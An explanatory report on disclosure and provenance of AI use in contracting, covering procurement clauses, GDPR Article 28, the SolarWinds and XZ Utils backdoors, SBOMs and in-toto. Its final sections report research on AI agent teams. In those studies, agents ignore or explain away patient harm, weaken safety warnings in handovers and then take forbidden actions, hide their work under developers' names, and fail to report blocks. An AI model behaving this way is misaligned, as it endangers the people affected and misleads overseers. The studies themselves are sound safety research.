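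The main argument for the clause is that government data needs protection wherever it goes. If only the prime contractor has duties, an agency's records may end up with a company that has not promised to protect them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that the final version provides "a stronger foundation" for protecting such data. The clause also covers records that reveal how the government works. An agency's questions to a chatbot, for example, could together show what the agency was investigating, even if no single question contained a secret.

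Nvidia asked GSA to base obligations on who handles the data instead of who built the model, and the final flow-down rule largely does. This is sensible for data protection but does little about undisclosed AI use, because a subcontractor can invent a source or draft a whole chapter with AI without handling any government data.

Private clients can borrow parts of the clause, as Zava recommends for contracts with AI vendors. Most have less bargaining power than GSA, but they can still ask for the terms that are easier for a contractor to meet. For example, a contractor that refuses to guarantee a model's accuracy may readily agree to name the models it uses and tell the client when they change.

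### What data protection law adds

Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, already has a rule for subcontractors that the client did not hire itself. The article applies when an organisation, called the controller, has an outside firm, called the processor, handle personal data on its behalf. Any further firm that the processor brings in to handle the data is commonly called a sub-processor.

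A processor can't hire a sub-processor without the controller's written authorisation. The controller can authorise a particular firm or give general permission. With general permission, the processor must still tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The processor must also place the same data protection duties on the sub-processor by contract. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller.

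Suppose a hospital hires a company to type up recorded consultations, and the company wants to use an outside AI transcription service. If the service handles the recordings on the hospital's behalf, the company needs the hospital's authorisation before sending them. If the service then mishandles them, the company can't defend itself by blaming the service.

Article 28 is stronger than most of the AI rules for two reasons. Its duties come from legislation, so they protect even a hospital with little bargaining power. The first processor is also liable for failures by the processors below it, so it has a reason to find out who is doing the work. General permission weakens the rule in practice if the controller receives a long list of suppliers and never reads it.

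But Article 28 applies only to jobs that involve personal data, so it would not cover a forecast of steel prices that uses none. It also does not mention AI. A processor that runs a language model on its own computers has not brought in another firm, so it needs no authorisation for a sub-processor, although its other duties still apply.

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Approval or disclosure | Tiers reached | Records | Penalty |
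|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian model clauses (optional) | Seller uses AI to provide goods or services | Written approval in advance | Seller, but the ban on listed systems covers the whole chain | Systems, uses, data and connected systems | Ordinary contract remedies |
| Australian panel templates | Agency asks a panel supplier for a quote | Details of proposed use, or no AI | Supplier | Detailed records if the agency allows AI | Ordinary contract remedies |
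| PPN 017 (optional) | Company bids for a contract | Answers to unscored questions | Bidder | None | None of its own |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Contract for "AI capabilities" | Disclosure within 30 days of award | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Processing records, and documents on request | Suspension of the AI, or removal costs for breaking bias rules |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Language model processes government data | Disclosure of language models | Suppliers in four AI roles | Documents on request | As in March, but with a cap and a chance to fix the problem |
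| GSA clause in force | Government buys AI that handles its data | Notice of material violations within 72 hours | Subcontractors that handle government data | Vetting records and attestations | Suspension, or removal costs up to 25% of the order |
| GDPR Article 28 | Outside firm handles personal data | Written authorisation of sub-processors | Every sub-processor | Evidence of compliance, open to audit | Fines, and first processor liable to the client |

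### A chatbot inside a word processor

Suppose an agency hires a consultancy to report on a job-training programme, and the consultancy gives one chapter to a freelancer. She has the chatbot built into her ordinary word processor draft three pages and suggest references, and she tells nobody. A lot of undisclosed AI use probably happens much like this.

The Australian approval clause clearly covers this kind of use, since it extends even to background research. It is less clear whether the consultancy is "using" AI when its freelancer does. An agency can settle this by defining the seller's use of AI to include its subcontractors' use. It should also require the consultancy to tell subcontractors about the rule, or the freelancer will break it without knowing it exists. Under the panel templates, the same chapter would be acceptable if the agency had approved the chatbot, but forbidden if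 the agency had not consented to AI.

Under the British note, the consultancy might have truthfully said in its bid, months before it hired the freelancer, that it did not intend to use AI.

If the consultancy's contract had contained the March draft of the American clause, it would have required disclosure of the chatbot, because the chatbot was an AI system used in performing the contract. The consultancy would have had to ask every subcontractor about every program. The freelancer's word processor almost exactly matches GSA's example of a product exempt under the June draft. The clause in force covers document tools with built-in AI only when the government is buying them, so the freelancer's use of her own program falls outside it unless the contracting official has specified otherwise.

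Whether Article 28 applies depends on what she gave the chatbot. If she pasted in interviews with named trainees, the agency should already have known that she was a sub-processor, and the software company may be one too. If she gave it only published statistics, the article does not apply, even if the chatbot made up its references.

One good reason to exempt office programs is that so many now have built-in chatbots that a duty to report every use would produce a notice with nearly every job, and clients would stop reading the notices. Australian agencies could face this problem if they insist on approving each use. But the exemption depends on where the chatbot is, not how much it contributed, and the same feature of a program may either correct a comma or invent a source.

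A disclosure rule would work better if it depended on what the AI did, as in the graduated approach Hwang and colleagues recommended. The freelancer would have to report the three pages and the references, but not a corrected comma. The rule would still rely on her honesty, but she wouldn't have to guess whether a word processor counts as AI.

### Evidence on compliance

There seem to be no published figures on how often contractors comply with these AI disclosure rules. The American clause has been compulsory for new contracts only since October, and the British questions create no continuing duty. The Deloitte cases are weak evidence about compliance because, although disclosure came late, it isn't clear that either contract required it sooner.

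The closest evidence comes from settings with other rules, and it is discouraging. King Features' ban did not prevent the Heat Index reading list, and most of the crowd workers who had unintentionally revealed their AI use did not admit it when asked. Government contractors have more to lose than crowd workers, which may make them more honest but also more careful about what they put in writing.

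A contractor also can't report AI use that it doesn't track. According to Paoli, Britain's accounting regulator warned in June 2025 that the four largest accounting firms, including Deloitte, were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Mallesons expects a similar difficulty with Australia's ban on listed systems, because suppliers may not monitor their own supply chains in a way an auditor could verify.

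An agency can roughly estimate compliance from its own files. Suppose it has 200 consulting contracts that require approval for AI use and has received ten requests. If it believes at least half of its consultants use AI, it should have received about 100 requests, so about 90 consultants are probably using AI without permission. The calculation doesn't identify them, and the estimate of half may be wrong. But a gap that large would justify asking all 200 directly and inspecting the drafts and records of a random few.

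GSA relies on attestations. A subcontractor's signature identifies someone who can be asked about a false statement, which may make people more careful. But a contractor can collect signatures from every firm below it without learning whether any firm checked that its statement was true, and a firm that signs in good faith may not know what its own freelancer did. Software companies have tried to address this by having computers create signed records during the work.

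## Records of origin in software supply chains

Software buyers needed such records early because a program usually contains components from people they have never met. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The average JavaScript project in the sample used 1,143 outside components. Its developers had chosen only about a tenth of these, and the rest were required by other components. Most of a program's authors are therefore several steps removed from its buyer.

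The origins of software are also easier to record than those of legal briefs and reading lists, because much of the work consists of exact steps that a machine performs on files, and a machine can record those steps.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In 2020 SolarWinds sent customers of its network-monitoring software, Orion, updates that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into their systems. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had broken into the machines that turned Orion's source code into the program customers install. Their malware waited for this process to start, swapped one source file for an altered copy and put the original back afterwards. The programmers saw nothing wrong in their code, and SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual. About 18,000 customers installed them before the security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor that December,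 while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer, with the power to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor about a month later because remote logins were taking half a second too long. By then the backdoor had mostly reached only test versions of Linux.

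The SolarWinds attacker was an outsider who changed the programmers' honest work after they had finished it, whereas the XZ Utils attacker was the person authorized to do the work. A contractor who uses AI without disclosing it may mean no harm, but the client's situation is more like the XZ Utils case, because a trusted delegate does something within their own step that nobody else sees.

### Lists of components

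A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 13 other countries set out what it should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). For each component, the list gives the name, version, producer, licence, other components it needs, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

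Anyone who leaves information out of an SBOM should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Clients could ask contractors to make the same distinction, since "we don't know whether our subcontractor used AI" is very different from "no".

An SBOM is most useful after someone finds a fault. When Freund announced his discovery, a company with good SBOMs could search them for the two affected versions of XZ Utils instead of examining every server. But an accurate SBOM would have given no warning beforehand, because the component really was XZ Utils. An SBOM can also carry its author's signature. According to CISA, the signature confirms who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but accuracy and completeness need separate checks.

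In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six software bill of materials (SBOM) tools on 3,287 projects in October 2024. On average, two tools agreed on only 8 to 13 percent of components, depending on the programming language. A year later, new versions of the tools agreed on 7 to 9 percent. The new version of a tool agreed with the old version on only about half of components.

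Wang and colleagues also compared the tools' output with a reference list of the components in 100 Python projects. The best tool found 58.5 percent of the components, but it produced usable lists for only 36 of the projects. The next best found 43 percent, three others found between 12 and 24 percent, and one found none. For both suppliers and licences, every tool was right less than 20 percent of the time.

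CISA is more optimistic, and justifies one of its 2026 changes by saying that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. The follow-up by Wang and colleagues gives little support for this. However, their results may understate accuracy for commercial software, because the tools were scanning other people's source code, and a company that creates an SBOM while building its own program has better information. The 2026 elements include a new field that shows at what stage the SBOM was created, so a buyer can tell whether it came from a source code scan or a build.

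The gaps can also be hard to notice. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that when GitHub's own tool had no version for a component, it left out everything that component depended on. Every indirect component it did list had a version number, so the record looked complete. About 70 percent of the Python projects had at least one directly chosen component with no version. None of the 10,000 lists met the US government's 2021 minimum, because none included supplier names.

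*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares two tools that list a program's components, Syft and Trivy. Syft listed 100 percent of components in Rust, a language whose projects keep orderly records, and Trivy listed 84 percent, but in JavaScript they listed only 44 and 33 percent. If a project had no lockfile, a file recording the exact version of each installed component, both tools produced an empty list. A hurried buyer could take that to mean the program had no outside components. Attackers can also exploit such weaknesses. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes attacks that make such tools produce a false list.

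Even a complete software bill of materials (SBOM) doesn't show how a programmer wrote the code. CISA suggests listing code copied from another project as a separate component, but code from a chatbot usually can't be traced to a specific project.

### A signed plan for the work

Signing each piece of work separately leaves gaps between the pieces. The paper *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Linux Mint, a free operating system. Every package in it was signed, but attackers broke into its website and sent users to an altered copy of the whole system. In response, Torres-Arias and colleagues built in-toto, a tool that checks the chain from start to finish.

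It relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a given signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The project's owner first writes and signs a plan. For each step, the plan lists whose keys may sign, how many of them must sign, and which files may go in and come out.

Suppose a programmer releases a source file, a build machine turns it into a program, and a third party packages the program for delivery. On finishing a step, each of them signs a record with the hashes of the files they started from and the files they produced. The buyer's computer then

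1. checks the signature and expiry date on the plan,
2. looks for enough valid signatures at every step,
3. compares the hashes, so that the source file in the build record must be the one the programmer released, and
4. runs any tests of the delivered files that the plan calls for, known as inspections.

If all these checks pass, the buyer knows that the right key-holders signed for every step and that the files they recorded match from one step to the next, but not whether anyone did a step well. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment* lists the security of individual steps as outside the tool's purpose.

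Torres-Arias and colleagues first assume that no developer is dishonest, then treat a dishonest one like a thief who has stolen that developer's key. The harm depends on which step the key covers. Someone with a translator's key can corrupt the translations but not the program, while someone with a tester's key can report tests that never took place (a "fake-check"). Whoever controls the key to the plan can rewrite everything. Torres-Arias and colleagues compared three real installations of in-toto with 30 past attacks and concluded that it could have addressed 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on the installation. Their paper predates both SolarWinds and XZ Utils.

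### Build levels, public logs and independent rebuilds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021, grades how far a buyer can trust a provenance record, which describes how a program was built. At build level 1, the record exists, but its author could easily have faked it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a programmer can't simply write a false one. At level 3, the service also keeps builds separate from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the code it is building. A high level is good evidence that a program came from particular source code through a particular process, if nobody has taken over the build service, but it doesn't show that the source code is safe.

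A transparency log makes signed records public and hard to rewrite. Its operator combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is among *n* others, the operator needs to supply only about

log₂ *n*

hashes, or 20 for a log with a million entries. Anyone can combine these with the entry's own hash and see whether they arrive at the published one. If the operator later changes an old entry, the final hash no longer fits the earlier ones that outsiders have saved. A company can watch such a log for signatures that it did not make, which may mean that someone has stolen its key. The log preserves false statements just as faithfully as true ones, and it helps only if someone reads it.

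Reproducible builds let people check a program without trusting the machine that built it. Two builds of the same source code normally differ slightly because build tools insert details such as the time or the order of files on the disk. If developers remove these differences, independent people can build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, either the program came from that source code or all the builders have the same problem. Matching hashes don't reveal flaws in the source code, since those appear in every copy.

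The table applies each tool to the two attacks.

| Tool | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | No warning | No warning, but a quick search for affected systems afterwards |
| in-toto | A second, independent build machine could have exposed the change | Exposed only if someone other than Jia Tan had written a plan requiring the release to match the public code |
| SLSA build levels | Stricter separation might have kept the attackers out | No help, since the build worked as intended |
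| Transparency log | No help, since SolarWinds signed the updates itself | No help, since Jia Tan published the release openly |
| Reproducible build | A rebuild from the programmers' code would have differed | A rebuild from the published package would have matched, backdoor included |

Jia Tan hid most of the XZ Utils backdoor in test files in the project's public code, but put the script that activated it only in the release package. Anyone who built XZ Utils from the public code would therefore have got a program without a working backdoor. Release packages often contained extra files for legitimate reasons, so this difference did not look suspicious.

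A second reviewer is the obvious protection against a dishonest insider. SLSA now has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to each change. This takes a company some time, but a project run by one tired volunteer may have no second person to ask, and Jia Tan gained access to such a project by offering to fill that role.

### A plan for a consultant's report

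The same method can cover work done by people. Suppose a client commissions a report from a consultancy, which gives the research to a subcontractor, Ana. An in-toto-style plan might look like this.

| Step | Who must sign | Files they must start from | Files they must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ana | Client's brief | Notes, source list and a copy of each source |
| Drafting | Ben | Ana's notes and source list | Draft |
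| Citation check | Chloe and Dan | Ben's draft and Ana's copies of the sources | Form with a yes or no for each citation |
| Sign-off | Elena | Ben's draft and the completed form | Approval of that exact draft |

In in-toto's own notation, the rule that the checkers must work on Ben's draft would read

`MATCH draft.docx WITH PRODUCTS FROM drafting`

The client should write the plan, or at least sign it, because a consultancy that controlled it could delete the citation check when a deadline was close. When a plan requires two people to sign a step, in-toto requires their reported results to match. Two people who write free comments will never produce identical files. They can if they fill in a standard form, although one might copy the other's answers.

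The client's software can then test several lies that someone might tell.

| What really happened | Does the plan expose it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the citations, and nobody signed for it | Yes, because the record is missing |
| Elena added a paragraph after the check | Yes, because the hash of the report no longer matches |
| A freelancer outside the plan did the check and signed it | Yes, because her key is not in the plan |
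| A freelancer outside the plan wrote the draft, and Ben signed it | No |
| Ben had a chatbot write the draft | No |
| Chloe and Dan filled in "yes" without opening a source | No |
| Ana invented a source | Not from the signatures, but an inspection could |

The plan catches missing steps, unauthorised signatures and changes between steps, but it can't show what Ben did between receiving the notes and signing the draft. Software has a milder form of this weakness, because a build step is usually a command that can be recorded exactly and repeated on another machine. Nobody can repeat Ben's drafting and get the same text, even if he works without AI. The client can repeat only the mechanical parts of the work, such as the calculations behind a table.

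Adding "I did not use AI" to the record Ben signs might make him more careful, but it wouldn't stop him from lying. Recording how he drafts, for instance with software that saves every keystroke, would expose a chapter he pasted in but not one he typed out from a second screen, and it would mean monitoring him all day.

The plan would still have prevented much of the trouble in the earlier cases. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a plan that assigned the citation check to a named lawyer would have stopped the brief because that lawyer's signature was missing. An inspection that searched a library catalogue for every title would have found the ten invented books in the Heat Index list, no matter who had signed for them. The plan is rigid, though. If Elena corrects a single comma, the hash changes and the checkers have to sign again, so people under pressure may start signing without looking.

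### American attestations and European duties

After the SolarWinds hack, the US government tried to make software suppliers vouch for their security practices. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* traces the policy to an executive order that President Biden signed in May 2021. Two memos from the White House budget office, in 2022 and 2023, told federal agencies to collect a standard form from a software producer before using its product. In it, the producer signed a statement that it followed certain secure practices, such as protecting the machines that built its software. In most cases, no outside auditor checked the statement.

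The Biden administration also wanted to add the form to the government's purchasing regulations, but the Trump administration withdrew that instruction, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On January 23, 2026, the budget office cancelled the requirement itself. Its director, Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form and may require suppliers by contract to provide an SBOM on request. CISA's new minimum elements, published six months later, are non-binding guidance.

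Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he writes that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too few practices. But if serious companies could sign easily, a signature did not help an agency choose between them. A signature would not have helped much with SolarWinds either, since a company that doesn't know about intruders in its build system can sign in good faith. The form was probably more useful as a deterrent to companies that knew they weren't following the required practices, because signing would mean making a false written statement to the government.

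The European Union has moved in the opposite direction with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network and is taking effect in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any severe security incident affecting a product, and any vulnerability in it that attackers are exploiting. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

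The duty covers products already on the market, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, manufacturers must report problems they become aware of but need not search their old products for them. For now, a manufacturer with poor records of its components may therefore have less to report than a careful one.

The act's remaining duties should reduce that advantage when they take effect on December 11, 2027 (Skadden, *Get Ready*, 2026). Manufacturers will then have to check the outside components they use and keep an SBOM in the product's technical files. The SBOM needs to cover only the components the product uses directly, which would be about a tenth of the total for the average JavaScript project in the GitHub study. Regulators can demand to see the SBOM, but manufacturers don't have to show it to customers, so a buyer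 who wants it still has to ask for it in the contract, as with disclosure of AI use in government contracts.

### Bills of materials for AI systems

An ordinary SBOM can show that a product contains a particular AI model, but not what the model learned from or where it sends data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of an SBOM for AI. They include the model's producer, the earlier models it derives from, its training data, and a hash of its file. They also describe how data moves through the system, including any outside AI services it calls and how its AI agents communicate with each other.

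A hospital could use such a list to discover that a transcription product sends its recordings to another company's model, which it might otherwise learn only from the small print, if at all. But the elements are voluntary. *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, was still proposing ways to get vendors to provide such lists a month later.

The list also describes a product rather than the work done with it, so it may show that a word processor includes a chatbot but not whether a freelancer used the chatbot to write chapter three. A client who downloads a model can compare the file with the hash, but one who uses the model over the internet never receives the file and needs other evidence of which model answered.

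### Labels for AI-assisted code

Open-source projects face something closer to the freelancer problem, because strangers send them proposed changes, known as pull requests, and a few maintainers decide what to accept. Many projects now ask contributors to label code that AI helped to write. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 137 of the 281 AI policies it examined in popular projects, or 49 percent, required disclosure. Another 131 gave no guidance, and 13 said contributors need not disclose. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that 51 percent of 118 policies required disclosure, but it counts Electron, whose policy only says "We encourage disclosure".

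The purpose of labelling AI use is usually practical. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a label helps maintainers judge which parts of a change the contributor understands and which depend heavily on a model, so they know where to look hardest. Labelling is extra work for contributors, and some fear that maintainers will treat their contributions differently. Many projects try to reassure them that labelling isn't meant to police their tools.

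The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adopted a rule of this kind with version 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), changes made with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag, and only a human can add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person who signs takes responsibility for the whole change, whatever tool wrote it. The signature therefore establishes who is accountable even if the contributor omits the tag, much as a lawyer's signature did in *Lacey*.

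Sasha Levin, the developer who drafted the rule, did not promise to enforce it, and by July 2026 the tag was in dispute. The format in Levin's original patch names both the AI tool and the model version. Christian Brauner (2026), another kernel developer, objected that this gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. He proposed replacing the names with "LLM" (large language model). Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for keeping them. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model tended to introduce a certain type of security flaw, developers could find the code it had helped to write. He did not know whether the names would ever prove useful for either purpose.

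Corbet also pointed out, in a later message about Brauner's patch, that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting changes. A contributor to that part of the kernel could follow the rule and the accepted change would still carry no tag. A competing patch, which appears in the test records of the kernel's automated checker syzbot, would have removed the tagging rule.

The little data available on compliance is not encouraging. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) counted AI labels on pull requests made in 2026. In eight well-known scientific Python projects, all of which ask for disclosure, the median project had a label on 4.56 percent of its pull requests. In 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43 percent. Asking may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

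Nobody knows how many of the unlabelled changes involved AI, so these figures are not compliance rates. If AI had helped with 30 percent of pull requests in the median Python project, the compliance rate would be about 15 percent. One person can also distort the count. In one project, half of the recorded changes carried a label, but a single maintainer had made 1,107 of the 1,145 labelled ones.

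Stricter rules might not produce more labels. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) warns that contributors may respond to a strict policy by not disclosing their AI use, as the freelancers who worked under bans did.

Disclosure would depend less on the contributor's honesty if coding agents labeled their own work, as some already do. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that some agents work through their own accounts or leave a signature in the description of a change. Many others edit the code under the developer's name and leave no mark.

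## How AI agents behave when they delegate to other agents

A coding agent that leaves no mark on the code may also have passed some of the work to other agents. In many products, a coordinating agent called an orchestrator splits a task into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both work this way. Users can't always see what passes between the agents. According to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Code showed researchers the reports that sub-agents sent to the orchestrator, but Codex did not.

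How well delegation works depends heavily on the model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) tested delegation with six models in one orchestration system for businesses. The two strongest had reliability scores of 0.85 and 0.86, while the models built for speed scored between 0.42 and 0.45. Orchestrators can also choose delegates poorly. In *DecisionBench* (2026), they picked the model with the best record on the relevant skill in only 14.2 percent of delegations. The rate rose to 29.5 percent when they could look up the records as they worked.

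Agents with different owners need a common format for handing over tasks. Google introduced one, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, follow its progress and collect the result. The hired agent doesn't have to reveal its reasoning, its tools or whether it passed the task on, so the hiring agent, like a client who hires a contractor, may not find out how the work was done or who did it.

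Markets in which agents hire unfamiliar agents are at an earlier stage. Tomašev and colleagues expect far more delegation between agents because developers are building the infrastructure for these markets. An agent in such a market could do a task itself, use a sub-agent with known abilities, hire a trusted agent or try an unfamiliar one. Researchers controlled the experiments below, so the results show how agents can behave but not how often companies let agents hire one another.

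### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, which included 28 sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Even one that treated only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95 percent would cost an average of

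(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

while the $1,000 budget would pay for only 14 treatments. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to trade one against the other.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

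The pattern changed in another task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's behaviour on another task.

A program that treats fewer patients scores lower on safety but also costs less, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse work. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because they think its choice reflects how a fully informed, well-intentioned decision-maker would weigh safety against cost.

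To find out why teams chose differently, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read every agent's records. The model noted whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, whether they had seen it miss patients, and whether they had tried to fix it. It had to quote evidence for each yes. Agents in teams ran such tests less often, and when they did see harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, because nobody looked after the whole program while each coder worked on its own module.

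They then tried many ways of closing the gap. The table shows how much some of these methods raised the safety score over the ordinary team's, averaged across the models. The middle column shows how much of the sepsis gain could be explained statistically by testing, noticing and fixing harm.

| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (points) | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing | Recommender gain (points) |
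|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. Its job was to make sure the whole program met the safety goal, and it could change any file. On the sepsis task, adding a safety lead brought the average team up to the level of a single agent. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the program's safety did not reliably help, which is what the volunteer's dilemma would suggest. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager did not reliably help either.

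Srinivasan and colleagues also tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap either, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This may be because reviewers approved modules one at a time, while the harm appeared only when the modules ran together. The group chat closed about nine-tenths of the gap for Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but none for Opus 4.6. It let agents raise problems without making any particular agent responsible for the whole system's safety.

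The manager wrote the safety specification before dividing up the work and shared it with every coder. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious about their own modules, which would explain why it worked best alongside a safety lead.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is much weaker in the recommender task. There, testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, and a safety lead alone had almost no effect. Even in the sepsis task, the researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so something else may have caused part of the difference.

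In a further set of tasks, agents had to write consulting proposals on subjects ranging from factory waste to evading sanctions. An AI judge scored the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single agent, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller even without the ethics lead.

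### What gets lost between agents

A safety lead can enforce only the rules it knows about. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings get lost when one agent hands work to another. In each of 1,296 trials, a reviewing agent read the full file and correctly identified a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handover note, and another agent chose an action without seeing the full file. The table shows some of the results.

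| Handover note | Warning lost its force | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the warning in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted the warning into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the approval for someone later to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

A warning could be weakened even when it was passed on. One agent still mentioned the missing approval in its note but called it a formality, and the next agent chose to send the document. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift".

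Sun and colleagues also restored the full warning to 64 damaged notes. Agents chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time before the repair and never after it. In a related test, adding a label with an explicit instruction to stop prevented every forbidden action, but when the researchers added only the fact that an approval was missing, agents still chose a forbidden action 73.4 percent of the time. A handover should therefore state what the next agent must not do, as well as the reason.

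These percentages don't show how often warnings disappear in practice. Sun and colleagues invented the tasks and designed several handovers to make warnings more likely to be dropped, for example by placing a deadline first. They also told the acting agents to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop them. In the trials with several stages, a model wrote the whole sequence in one response, so those trials don't measure the loss at each handover.

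Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents play a small text game with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Liu compared these chains with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. Across 56 games and six models, the chains lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history. By the end, a chain had got about as far as the single agent had after playing four times.

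The notes were long enough to hold the rules. The weakest model won 95.8 percent of the time with a note written by the game's designer and 0.6 percent of the time without a note. Chains that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself.

Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. When the writer of each note could read the record of every earlier game, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games with the largest losses, even though the next player still received only 300 characters. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list changed little. Liu's results suggest that a chain of agents can avoid much of the loss by writing every handover from the original record, whereas Williamson's model assumes that each step loses a fixed share. People could do the same, but they would take much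 longer to reread the whole file.

An orchestrator sometimes has a detail that its sub-agent needs but doesn't pass it on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) found this omission in 29 of 292 programs that orchestrators had built through a coding sub-agent. Among compliance-review programs, those with this omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

Information can also get lost going back up the chain. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a website's rules blocked a sub-agent from opening a page. The sub-agent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending the same request. Human contractors can also fail to report problems, but a person who gets the same impossible request several times will usually say that it can't be done.

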